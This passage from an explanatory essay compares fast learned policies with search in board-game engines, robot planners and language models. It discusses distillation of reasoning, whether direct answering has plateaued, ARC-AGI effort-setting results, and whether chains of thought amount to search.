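Against other programs, its rating on Lichess was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings of human and program opponents may not be comparable, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. When opponents played on, the transformer sometimes failed to finish won games because it kept switching between different ways of winning. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them had an estimated winning chance above 99%,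 so the program did use some search.

They also held a tournament that included two programs trained through self-play, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero:

| System | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer, and Stockfish as its teacher | 2,299 | 2,711 |

The transformer was 412 points behind its teacher, so it would score about 9% against its teacher. Stockfish did better still, at 2,935, when given 1.5 seconds per position, roughly the time the teacher needed to go through all the moves. Making the transformer larger helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and then doubling the size added 40. In smaller experiments with a fixed number of parameters, networks deeper than 16 layers did no better.

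The programs differ in size, training and the information they receive about the game, so comparisons between rows are rough. Even so, Leela's network without search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. Again, a network playing without search nearly matched an older system that used search, but was still weaker than the same network with search.

"Without search" also needs a qualification, because by the definition used so far the program does search, though only one move deep. The transformer estimates the value of every legal move, about 30 on average, and the program picks the one with the highest value. The estimates don't depend on one another, so the network can compute them at the same time, and the calculation gets no deeper than one forward pass. Leela's policy network, which proposes moves in a single pass, had a rating of 2,292, almost the same as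 the transformer's.

### A language model's architecture at the board

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, brought the comparison closer to language models. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer, built on the architecture of Google's Gemini models, entirely on games written as text. Given a chess position, it lists legal moves with their estimated winning chances, then picks one. It can also write out the position that results from a move, so a search program can use the model instead of a chess engine to track the game.

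| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 50 rating points. The ratings are estimates based on Stockfish's results in fast games, which the slower versions of this system could not play within the time limit. Even "without search", the model writes a list of evaluated moves before choosing one, so its play is closer to a reply with short steps than to an immediate answer.

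The balance between learned judgment and search varied by game. The model alone was only 98 Elo points stronger than a basic search with random playouts in Connect Four, but 713 points stronger in Hex. Adding 500 simulations per move added another 347 points in Connect Four and 335 in Hex, although part of these gains may come from a better way of reading the model's estimates. The researchers suspect that the games' relative complexity explains the difference, but they have not established the cause.

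### Planners that beat search

In robotics, learned planners have recently done better than the searches they replaced. Two studies from 2026 used the same world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. The model converts camera images into short lists of numbers and predicts in that form. The usual way to plan with it is the cross-entropy method, which samples many sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where each one leads, and samples again around the best ones. The method starts from scratch for each new plan.

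Huang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026), in *LeFlow*, trained a network to propose a path from the current scene to the goal. A second small network works out which actions would follow the path. On four simulated tasks, the system succeeded more often than the search and took much less time:

| Task | Search | LeFlow | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 82.0% | 100.0% | 14.4× |
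| Pushing a T-shaped block | 89.3% | 95.2% | 11.4× |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 68.0% | 86.8% | 11.8× |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 73.3% | 100.0% | 4.5× |

LeFlow learned from recordings of the tasks being performed, sometimes by expert controllers, rather than from the search's plans. The search used these recordings only through the world model. This difference probably helps explain how LeFlow could beat the search, which would be harder for a model that only copied the search's plans. LeFlow also kept some deliberation. It generated 64 possible paths, used the world model to check where each would lead, and chose the best. Without this check, success on the reaching task fell from 87.5% to 77.0%.

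Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, trained a network to draft a plan, receive the world model's prediction of the result and revise the plan, three times in all. That takes 20 predicted steps per plan, compared with 45,000 for their version of the search. During training, the researchers measured how far from the goal the world model predicted each plan would end up, and adjusted the planner to reduce that distance. They did not train it to copy actions from the recordings.

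An early version kept approaching the goal without reaching it. Training rewarded it for reaching the goal at the end of a five-part plan, but in use it carried out only the first part before planning again, so each new plan postponed the arrival. Bansal and colleagues fixed this by rewarding it for arriving after the number of steps the recorded example had taken, and for staying there afterwards. The trained planner had to be retrained for this new objective, which a search could have adopted immediately.

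The new planner beat the search on all four tasks when both had the same starting positions and goals. The paper's headline 98% success rate for pushing the block is less reliable because it comes from the best of eleven sets of 50 trials. The average over all eleven was 94.5%. The search was also very sensitive to its settings. It succeeded on that task 34% of the time when it planned again after every part, and 90% when it completed the whole plan before planning again.

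Both studies cover short, simulated tasks. Both planners still use the world model before acting, but they replace a compute-heavy search with much less deliberation. Huang and colleagues expect longer plans to be harder, because the world model's errors build up over more steps.

### Training away the written steps

For language models, the equivalent experiment is to train a model to give the answer without the steps that led to it. Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta did this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). The title uses psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, intuitive thinking (System 1). The researchers had a Llama 2 model answer questions with several slow methods, and sampled it repeatedly. Where enough samples agreed, they discarded the intermediate text and trained the model to produce the final answer directly.

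One task was to join the last letters of a list of words. The original model got 30.0% right when it answered directly, and 44.5% when it first rewrote the question more clearly. After training, it got 98.0% right answering directly. The trained model could do better than the rewriting method it learned from because checking for agreement between samples filtered out many of that method's mistakes. The approach also worked for ignoring biased or irrelevant information in a prompt and for judging the quality of other models' replies.

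Distillation failed on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, where the slow method was an ordinary chain of thought. The distilled model was far less accurate than when it wrote out the steps. Rewriting a question or ignoring a distraction changes how the model approaches a task, while a word problem requires a series of results that depend on one another. If training removes all the steps at once, the network has to learn on its own how to do the whole calculation internally.

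Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed the steps gradually instead. They first trained a model to write a complete chain of thought. They then deleted the first few tokens of the chain from the training examples, trained the model until it adjusted, and repeated this until only the answer remained. At each stage, the model had to do only a little more of the calculation internally.

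With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it could not multiply numbers longer than four digits. The same network could therefore perform the calculation, but ordinary training did not produce the weights for it. This fits the theory, because shallow circuits can multiply long numbers. The model also benefits from the many forward passes it gets while writing the answer itself, which has 17 or 18 digits.

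The researchers also applied the method to Mistral 7B, which then solved more than 50% of the GSM8K problems without writing any steps. In 2022, the far larger PaLM had solved only 17.9% without steps. The comparison is uneven because Mistral was specially trained for such problems, while PaLM only had examples in its prompt. But Mistral's result shows that Yu and colleagues failed on GSM8K at least partly because of their training method. Mistral still did better when it wrote its steps, so gradual removal recovered only part of the benefit.

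Training can also replace a search that happens before the model starts on a question. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) trained a small model to write instructions for a larger one, replacing the repeated testing and rewriting of prompts. On the logic puzzles in Web of Lies, the larger model's accuracy was 52.5% with an ordinary prompt, 67.5% with prompts from an evolutionary search, and 90.1% with the small model's instructions. The test had fewer than 50 puzzles. The larger model could still use up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning on each one, so training replaced the search for good instructions but not the reasoning at the time of answering.

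### When the student learns to deliberate

DeepSeek's distilled models are a different case, despite their name. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1's help. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they reason better than the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. On AIME 2024, the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6% of the problems with one sample. The same base model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead of R1's solutions.

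DeepSeek trained its small distilled models on both the chain of thought $z$ and the answer $y$, which means training $p_\theta(z, y \mid x)$, so they learned to deliberate at length, as R1 does. Yu and colleagues deleted the intermediate text and trained only $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, so their model could skip the deliberation. The distilled models take less compute to run because they have fewer parameters, but they may still write thousands of tokens per problem, so their scores are not evidence of how well they answer directly.

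Schultz and colleagues trained a board-game model in a similar way. They fine-tuned it on search trees written out as text, including the moves considered, the resulting positions and the values passed back up the tree. The model then searched to the requested depth and breadth within a single response, and its tree had the right shape in 99.6% of sampled positions. In one example, it first preferred a move to d6, then looked one move further ahead and found that a capture on g6 was the only way to win. It played better with larger trees, which took more tokens. Training had put the search procedure into the weights, so the model still had to carry out a search for every position.

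Training on reasoning text can be a step towards direct answers. Deng and colleagues first trained their model on the full chain of reasoning, then began to shorten it. R1's distilled models went through only the first of these stages.

### What the fast policy depends on

A fast policy needs something better than itself to learn from. Anthony and colleagues point out that in each round, the new apprentice can be no stronger than the search it learns from. Progress therefore depends on how far the search is ahead of the current apprentice and how closely the next apprentice can match the search. Ruoss and colleagues had only a fixed teacher, and think their method is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than that teacher. In expert iteration, the limit rises because the search improves along with the network.

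This improvement is possible in a board game because the rules determine exactly what each move leads to and who has won, so even a program that can barely play can generate useful examples. Mathematics with checkable answers and programming with test cases allow similar checks, but for many other questions nobody has a reliable one. Yu and colleagues used agreement between samples instead. If most samples make the same mistake, though, the model learns to make it faster and more consistently. LePlanner shows that the teacher does not have to be a search, since it learned from a world model's predictions, but it still needed a way to score plans that was more reliable than its own first attempts.

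Search also usually makes the improved policy stronger. AlphaGo Zero gained about 2,100 Elo points from it, Leela 440 and the model of Schultz and colleagues up to 286, although the three scales are not comparable. Search cannot improve a network that already plays perfectly, however, and Jones's best programs matched perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board. Chess and Go programs have not reached perfect play, and mathematics has no obvious equivalent, because people can always pose a harder problem.

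How much a network can take over also depends on how often similar questions come up. Millions of chess games share the same tactical patterns, so training a network on 24 years of Stockfish's calculations can be worthwhile. A new theorem may require a combination of ideas that no earlier problem required. Training on the finished proof would help the model with later problems of that kind, but a person or program would first have to find the proof without that training.

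## Has direct answering stopped improving?

In chess and Go, networks that play without search kept getting stronger, though systems that use search stayed ahead. The evidence for language models is harder to interpret, partly because people can mean different things when they say direct answering has reached a plateau.

The claim that direct answering has reached a limit can mean three things. The first is a *ceiling*, beyond which more training doesn't improve a model's direct answers. This is the only meaning that implies progress has stopped. The second is a *slow climb*, in which models keep improving, but so slowly that reaching a good level this way would be too expensive. The third is a *lasting gap*, in which direct answers improve at a reasonable rate, but the same model always does better if it reasons first.

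### What each claim needs as evidence

To show a ceiling, researchers would need a series of models trained by the same recipe with increasing computation, all answering in the same way. The scores would have to level off well below full marks, because a plateau near full marks may be caused by the test. In late 2026, five models from three companies all scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Five models are unlikely to reach the limits of their abilities at exactly the same score, so the test may explain the match.

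Accuracy can also stay flat before it rises. Snell found in his dissertation that on some benchmarks, it starts to improve only once pretraining has brought a model's prediction error below a certain level. Fine-tuning on the task made the improvement begin in weaker models, in some cases giving them an ability that otherwise appeared only in models with over 90 times as much training computation. A few poor scores from small models therefore don't establish an upper limit on accuracy.

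A slow climb is a claim about a slope. Suppose that a test score $S$ rises by $b$ points each time a developer multiplies the training computation $C$ by ten:

$$S(C) = S_0 + b \log_{10}(C/C_0)$$

Gaining another $g$ points then takes $10^{g/b}$ times as much computation. With $b$ = 15, a gain of 30 points takes 100 times as much, which a large company might manage over some years. With $b$ = 5, the same gain takes a million times as much, which is impractical even though scores still rise with computation.

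To show that the gap between reasoning and direct answering lasts, researchers would need to test one model with reasoning on and off, then test its successors the same way. The questions would have to be hard enough that neither mode scores close to the maximum. Otherwise the gap would shrink simply because the higher score has no room left to rise.

All these measurements also require some control over the length of the reply, because "non-reasoning" models often write out short steps.

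### A bigger model or more attempts

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer should use a fixed amount of computation to pretrain a larger model or to let a smaller one work longer on each question. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

The smaller model could use its extra computation to revise its answer repeatedly, seeing its earlier attempts each time, or to search through partial solutions, guided by a verifier that scored individual steps. The researchers had to fine-tune the model for both, because prompting alone did not produce useful revisions or judgments.

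They also sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, based on how often the model succeeded in 2,048 attempts at each problem, so "hard" means hard for this model. The model did best on easy problems when it revised one answer repeatedly, but did better on harder ones when it combined revisions with fresh starts. Choosing the best mixture for each level matched or beat a standard method, in which a verifier picks from many sampled answers, with as little as a quarter of the computation.

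The exchange rate between the two kinds of spending follows from two rules of thumb. Pretraining a model with $N$ parameters on $D_{\text{pre}}$ tokens takes about $6ND_{\text{pre}}$ operations, and generating $D_{\text{inf}}$ tokens with it takes about $2ND_{\text{inf}}$. A model $M$ times larger multiplies both amounts by $M$. A developer who keeps the smaller model can put everything saved into answering, which multiplies the computation available for answers by

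$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pre}}}{D_{\text{inf}}}\,(M-1)$$

Snell and colleagues compared their model with one about 14 times larger. For the three levels of use they considered, the formula gives:

| Tokens generated per token of pretraining | Extra computation for the smaller model's answers |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

If people will use the model only lightly, training a smaller one saves enough computation for hundreds of attempts at each question. If they will use it heavily, that saving is spread over so many answers that the smaller model can use only about 16 times its usual computation on each.

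The smaller model generally did better on the three easier levels, sometimes on the fourth, and under light use. The larger model tended to do better on the hardest problems and under heavy use. Extra attempts barely helped on the very hardest problems.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the argument that hard questions need deliberation. On questions where the smaller model hardly ever succeeded, revision and search had few good attempts to build on, and more pretraining, the method that had supposedly reached its limit, helped more. The setup even favoured the smaller model in some respects. Snell and colleagues did not count the 2,048 samples they used to judge difficulty, and they gave the larger model only one attempt. They also enlarged that model without giving it more training text, which may not be the best use of pretraining computation.

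But these were the methods of mid-2024. Nobody had trained the model by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, so the result does not show that o1's approach would fail on the same problems. Both models were also writing worked solutions, so the result compares one short piece of deliberation by a large model with many by a small one. It does not show how well models can do when they answer immediately.

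The trade can look far more favourable with better verifiers and a careful choice of method. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters overtook one with 405 billion on MATH-500, and that a 7-billion-parameter model beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The best method again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Because verifiers helped these small models choose among their attempts, the results are stronger evidence for the value of a good verifier than for any limit on the 405-billion-parameter model.

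The exchange rate also leaves out two problems that Snell discusses in his dissertation. Users have to wait, and the model repeats work when several people ask related questions, which is Gershman and Goodman's old complaint about memoryless algorithms. One of his remedies, "sleep-time compute", has the model study a text before any question about it arrives. This saves computation when many questions share the same text, and it helps most when the questions are easy to predict from it. On a software task, preparing in advance gave better results when the model had little time to answer, but ordinary reasoning did better when it had more, so preparation could replace only some of the deliberation.

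### The price of reasoning in pretraining

Slow improvement in direct answering would be easier to judge if we knew how much pretraining a reasoning model saves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tries to estimate this in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It uses a "compute-equivalent gain", which here means how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

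The calculation starts with older models from the same family. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to their benchmark scores, showing how the score rises with training computation. A standard curve of this kind is

$$s(C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\log_{10} C)}}$$

Epoch then took the reasoning model's score, read off the computation at which the curve reaches it, and divided by the computation that went into the ordinary model:

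$$\text{gain} = \frac{s^{-1}(\text{score of the reasoning model})}{C_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

Suppose the ordinary model scores 50% and the reasoning model 75%. If $b$ is 1.1, raising the score from 50% to 75% along the curve takes ten times as much computation, so the gain is tenfold. If $b$ is half as large, the same difference in scores gives a 100-fold gain. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the slope of a curve that Epoch had to fit to few models.

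Epoch estimated that o1's gain over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training computation. Across several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models and three benchmarks, the gains were broadly between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch could not make the same calculation for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok because it had too few data points for a good curve.

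Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain for several reasons. Reasoning models write longer answers, so the measured gain combines the effects of training and of answer length. Some of the pairings are guesses. Pretraining methods also improved over the period, and the curve includes that improvement in the effect of extra computation. This probably makes pretraining look more effective, and reasoning training less valuable, than they are.

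Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that training computation grows about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months and a hundredfold increase about 40. If the trends held, ordinary models would reach the level of the first reasoning models within a few years, though reasoning models would have improved by then too. Epoch warns that there may not be enough text to train an ordinary model that matches very large gains from reasoning.

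These figures are evidence that direct answering has improved slowly on hard mathematics and science questions. They are not evidence for or against a ceiling, because the method uses an S-shaped curve that keeps rising towards full marks, which assumes that more pretraining would eventually have worked.

### A test designed to resist stored answers

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a good place to look for a limit on direct answering because their designers tried to create tasks that can't be solved from memory. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the series in *ARC Prize 2025* as a measure of how well a system generalises to new tasks from a few examples.

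ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks, tested o1-preview as soon as it came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these scores on ARC-AGI-1, all with the same prompt:

| Model | Public puzzles | Semi-private puzzles | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 0.3 |
| o1-mini | 12.8% | 9.5% | 3.0 |
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% | 4.2 |

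OpenAI's reasoning model, o1-preview, scored more than twice as high as the company's ordinary model. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic had announced no training in long reasoning, matched o1-preview on the public puzzles in a fourteenth of the time. On the semi-private puzzles, which developers cannot study beforehand, it scored four points lower than o1-preview. The gap between the two companies' ordinary models was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's ordinary model and o1-preview.

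GPT-4o could also score higher than 5% with the same weights. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised its score to 43% by having it write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples. This took a great deal of deliberation, which Greenblatt organised rather than the model.

ARC Prize argued at the time that a model answering at once can only reapply programs it has memorised, whereas writing intermediate steps lets it combine those programs. It also expected models like o1 to keep struggling with problems that need entirely new reasoning, because they had memorised ways of reasoning instead of answers. That expectation has not held on ARC Prize's own benchmarks. By November 2026, it listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which tightly limited computation, had scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

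Those are headline scores of models that can reason at length. Results at different effort settings reveal more about what the reasoning adds. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) give the following for ARC-AGI-2:

| Effort | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.2% | not reported |
| Medium | 71.7% | not reported |
| High | 72.1% | 88.3% |
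| Max | did not finish | 90.4% |

Opus 4.8 gained about ten points between low and high effort, nearly all of them by the medium setting. Opus 5 scored another 16 points higher at the same high setting. So the gains from reasoning level off too, if the weights stay the same. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this leveling off as typical when a model gets more time to think. However, the models still reason at every one of these settings, including low effort.

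### When "none" costs more than "max"

The best recent test with reasoning switched off comes from ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the earlier puzzles with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reported that model's results at six effort settings.

It ran the model in two harnesses, the programs that show the game to the model and carry out its moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's input limit.

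| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

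In the Standard harness, maximum effort beat no reasoning by 27.5 points. But no reasoning scored twice as well as low effort, so more reasoning did not always raise the score. No reasoning was also the most expensive setting, costing nearly twice as much as maximum effort, so turning reasoning off did not save computation.

The likely explanation is that a model can work things out over the course of a game without reasoning before each move. One of Astra's notes comes from frame 708, and over that many turns a model can try things, write down what it learned and build on it. ARC Prize describes notes that track objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in shorthand. With reasoning off, Astra may have put more of its working into these notes, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may have done that work in hidden reasoning, which the harness discards. ARC Prize does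 not explain the dip, so this is a guess, but the dip disappears in the harness that preserves the reasoning.

The harness affected the score more than the effort setting did. Switching to the Provider Adapter raised the no-reasoning score by 61.5 points. Similarly, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation roughly tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Condensing also reduced the number of tokens it wrote. A comparison between effort settings can therefore measure how much earlier context the model keeps.

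In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 held the record on ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2% at high effort. Less than two months later, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off, apparently in the same kind of harness. Although the models come from different companies and Astra had its notes, the result follows the pattern seen in board games, where a newer network without search matches an older system that uses it.

### The same weights, with reasoning off

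Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, could answer with or without "extended thinking". Because both modes use the same weights, Epoch AI could separate the effect of training from the effect of extra thinking. It assumed that Claude 3.7 was essentially Claude 3.5 with some reasoning training, and compared the old model, the new one with thinking off, and the new one with thinking on.

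Training and thinking each accounted for roughly half of the gain. Because these gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2 times from each. So a model trained to reason was clearly better than its predecessor even when it did not use the long chain of thought.

With thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the improvement that Epoch credits to training may come from more reasoning in the visible reply. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens as it did with thinking off. The three conditions are better described as short steps, somewhat longer steps and a long trained chain of thought, and none of them is an immediate answer.

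The same doubt applies to the whole period. DatologyAI cites 2.2-fold yearly growth in the length of replies from non-reasoning models. At that rate, replies would become nearly five times as long in two years.

Training data also make it harder to separate ordinary models from reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 is the ordinary model that people usually compare with R1, but Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1 built on the older V2.5. The gap between V3 and R1 is therefore a poor measure of what reasoning training adds, and V3's own scores are a poor measure of what pretraining alone can do.

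It is hard to say how much such borrowed reasoning improves ordinary replies. Snell and his collaborators found a reason for caution in 2023, when they trained open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had picked up ChatGPT's style, and on benchmarks outside the training material they barely improved and in some cases got worse. Imitating ChatGPT on a single narrow task worked much better. Competition mathematics is fairly narrow, so training on reasoning could well improve a model there without making it better at everything.

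Epoch AI's benchmark data showed non-reasoning models improving fairly slowly on a mock version of AIME, with reasoning models far above them. In mid-2025, this was consistent with both a slow climb and a lasting gap. Astra's results from September 2026 could mean that the gap between the two modes has widened or that it has narrowed. In the Standard harness, reasoning nearly doubled the score. In the other harness, it added only two or three points, but the model already scored 96.7% without reasoning and couldn't gain much more. Maximum reasoning effort still cut the shortfall from full marks by more than half, from 3.3 points to 1.4.

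The Claude and Astra comparisons use different tests and different definitions of "off", so they shouldn't be combined into a trend. In both, turning reasoning up to its maximum helps, which supports a lasting gap of uncertain size. The lower mode also improved in both. Claude 3.7 with thinking off beat Claude 3.5, and Astra with reasoning off beat the summer's best reasoning score. These gains are evidence against a ceiling, at least for replies that leave room for some working. For competition mathematics, the evidence best fits a slow improvement in direct answering.

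A model could reach a limit when it has to give the final answer in its first few tokens, even while its ordinary replies keep improving because they contain more steps. None of the comparisons above could detect this.

### Why o1's release does not settle it

The most famous evidence for a plateau is the jump on AIME from 12% for GPT-4o to 74% for o1. The jump would be the same size whether ordinary models were going to stay at 12% or gain five points a year. To tell which is true, we need to know how fast ordinary models improved before and after o1.

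The jump also had several causes. OpenAI introduced reinforcement learning on chains of thought, trained on the new data this produced, and let the model write much longer answers. Epoch AI thinks the early reasoning models took less than 20% more training computation than their ordinary counterparts, so the amount of training probably doesn't explain most of the gain. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the training method, the data and the longer answers.

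Comparing o1 with its successor, o3, doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI increased the computation for reasoning training about tenfold between the two. OpenAI may also have built o3 on GPT-4.1, a newer ordinary model than GPT-4o. Some of the apparent growth in deliberation's advantage may therefore have come from a better starting model.

Developers could increase reasoning training tenfold so quickly because it began as a small part of the total budget. Epoch calculated that if it kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the limit of total training computation within perhaps a year, then slow to the general rate of about fourfold a year. Until it slows, any method that grows at the general rate will seem to stand still by comparison.

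A cleaner experiment would start from a single base model and train two versions with the same amount of computation, one to reason at length and one on ordinary worked solutions. Each version would then answer the same questions in three ways: immediately, with a fixed number of short steps, and with no limit on tokens. Repeating this at several model sizes would show how quickly each way of answering improves with size. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 provide a few of these measurements at one size. However, it is uncertain how the two models are related, and there was no limit on how much the model wrote when its thinking was off.

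## Is the written reasoning a search?

A long chain of thought could improve a model's answers in two ways. The model might be searching, which means trying possible solutions, rejecting bad ones and keeping the best. Or it might be carrying out a long calculation with no alternatives to choose between, like someone keeping track of a ball under one of five cups as the cups are moved around. A single chain may do both.

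Whether the written reasoning is a routine calculation or a search affects how much of it direct answers could eventually replace. In a routine calculation, the model already knows the method, and gradual training may move more of the steps inside the network. A search may find a solution that no learned method would have produced directly. Some safety researchers also think that systems that search carry different risks.

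### What a search needs

Besides generating, evaluating and choosing among alternatives, a search that follows one line at a time needs a way to return to an earlier state when that line fails. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, describes such problems in terms of states (here, partial solutions), actions that change them, a rule for what each action leads to, and rewards for reaching the goal. In the systems Li surveys, a language model may propose actions, rate states or predict results, while an ordinary program runs the search. A single chain of thought has no such program, so the model has to do everything in its own text:

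| Requirement | Tree search program | Single long chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | The program requests several next steps from one state | The model writes one step and may later write a different one |
| Evaluation | A verifier, or the model itself, scores each state | The model may write a judgment such as "too high", or drop a line without comment |
| Choice | A fixed rule picks the next state, for example the one with the highest score | The model's next-token probabilities determine what it works on next |
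| Return | The program restores a saved state | The model restates an earlier point and continues from there |

Countdown, a version of the game of 24 in which the target varies, shows how a search can fit into one text. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example: make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. A depth-first search follows each line to its end before trying another:

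1. It multiplies 2 by 5, which leaves 3 and 10. It tries 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7, then goes back to the start.
2. It multiplies 2 by 3, which leaves 5 and 6. It tries 11 and 1, then goes back again.
3. It adds 2 and 3, which leaves 5 and 5. These add up to 10.

Most people would see immediately that the three numbers add up to 10. But a program can write out every step of this search, including the dead ends, and a language model can learn to produce such text.

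The text gets long quickly. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 1,152 possible paths for four numbers. There are six pairs to combine, then three, then one, with four operations each time:

$$(6 \times 4) \times (3 \times 4) \times (1 \times 4) = 1{,}152$$

The earlier figure of 3,888 for the game of 24 is higher because it counts both orders of each subtraction and division. With five numbers, a written search can take 60,000 tokens.

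### DeepSeek's failed tree search

An obvious way to build a language model that searches is to copy AlphaGo Zero. DeepSeek tried this early in R1's development, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes the failure. The researchers prompted a model to divide its answers into tagged reasoning steps, so that a program could arrange them in a tree. Monte Carlo tree search then looked for answers to training questions, guided by a value model that estimated how promising each partial answer was. DeepSeek trained both models on the results and repeated the process, much as Anthony and colleagues had done in Hex.

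One obstacle to DeepSeek's search was the number of possible texts, because a language model picks from tens of thousands of tokens at every point, far more than the legal moves in a chess position. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, which could leave it stuck on a solution that was better than similar ones but not the best. The other obstacle was the value model, which guided every step, so its mistakes affected everything the search produced. DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge partial answers precisely, whereas AlphaGo's success had depended on a value model that kept improving.

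DeepSeek could still improve answers by pairing tree search with a value model trained in advance, but it could not get search and the model to improve each other in a loop. Other groups working on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer, routinely report gains of 10 to 40% from tree search over taking the model's most likely continuation, according to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

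DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps, the process supervision that had worked well for Lightman and colleagues. It found that general reasoning does not divide clearly into steps, and that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models could be unsatisfactory, and people could not label enough steps. Step-level reward models did help to rank finished answers and guide searches, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit did not justify the extra computation. DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not prove that either method is unworkable, but it achieved R1's results without them.

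OpenAI has not disclosed a search algorithm in o1 either. It describes reinforcement learning on a chain of thought, and where it reports selecting among many answers, the selection took place outside the chain. In the programming olympiad, for example, the specially trained version of o1 scored 213. When it could submit 10,000 programs per problem, it scored 362.14, above the threshold for a gold medal, without a strategy for choosing which programs to submit. The contest's scoring evaluated the programs. This is a search over complete programs, and it doesn't show whether each chain of thought is also a search.

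### Signs of revision in R1-Zero

DeepSeek nevertheless credits its training with improving "in-context search", meaning search within a single text. As part of its evidence, it counted how often R1-Zero's responses used ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Three people chose the words. The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

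The count is weak evidence of search. R1-Zero's responses also grew much longer, so reflection may not have taken up a larger share of them. The list includes "but" and "however", which often have nothing to do with checking. The late rise in "wait" came around the time DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length.

DeepSeek's best-known example is a problem that asks for the sum of the real solutions, for $a > 1$, of

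$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

An intermediate version of R1-Zero squared both sides twice and got

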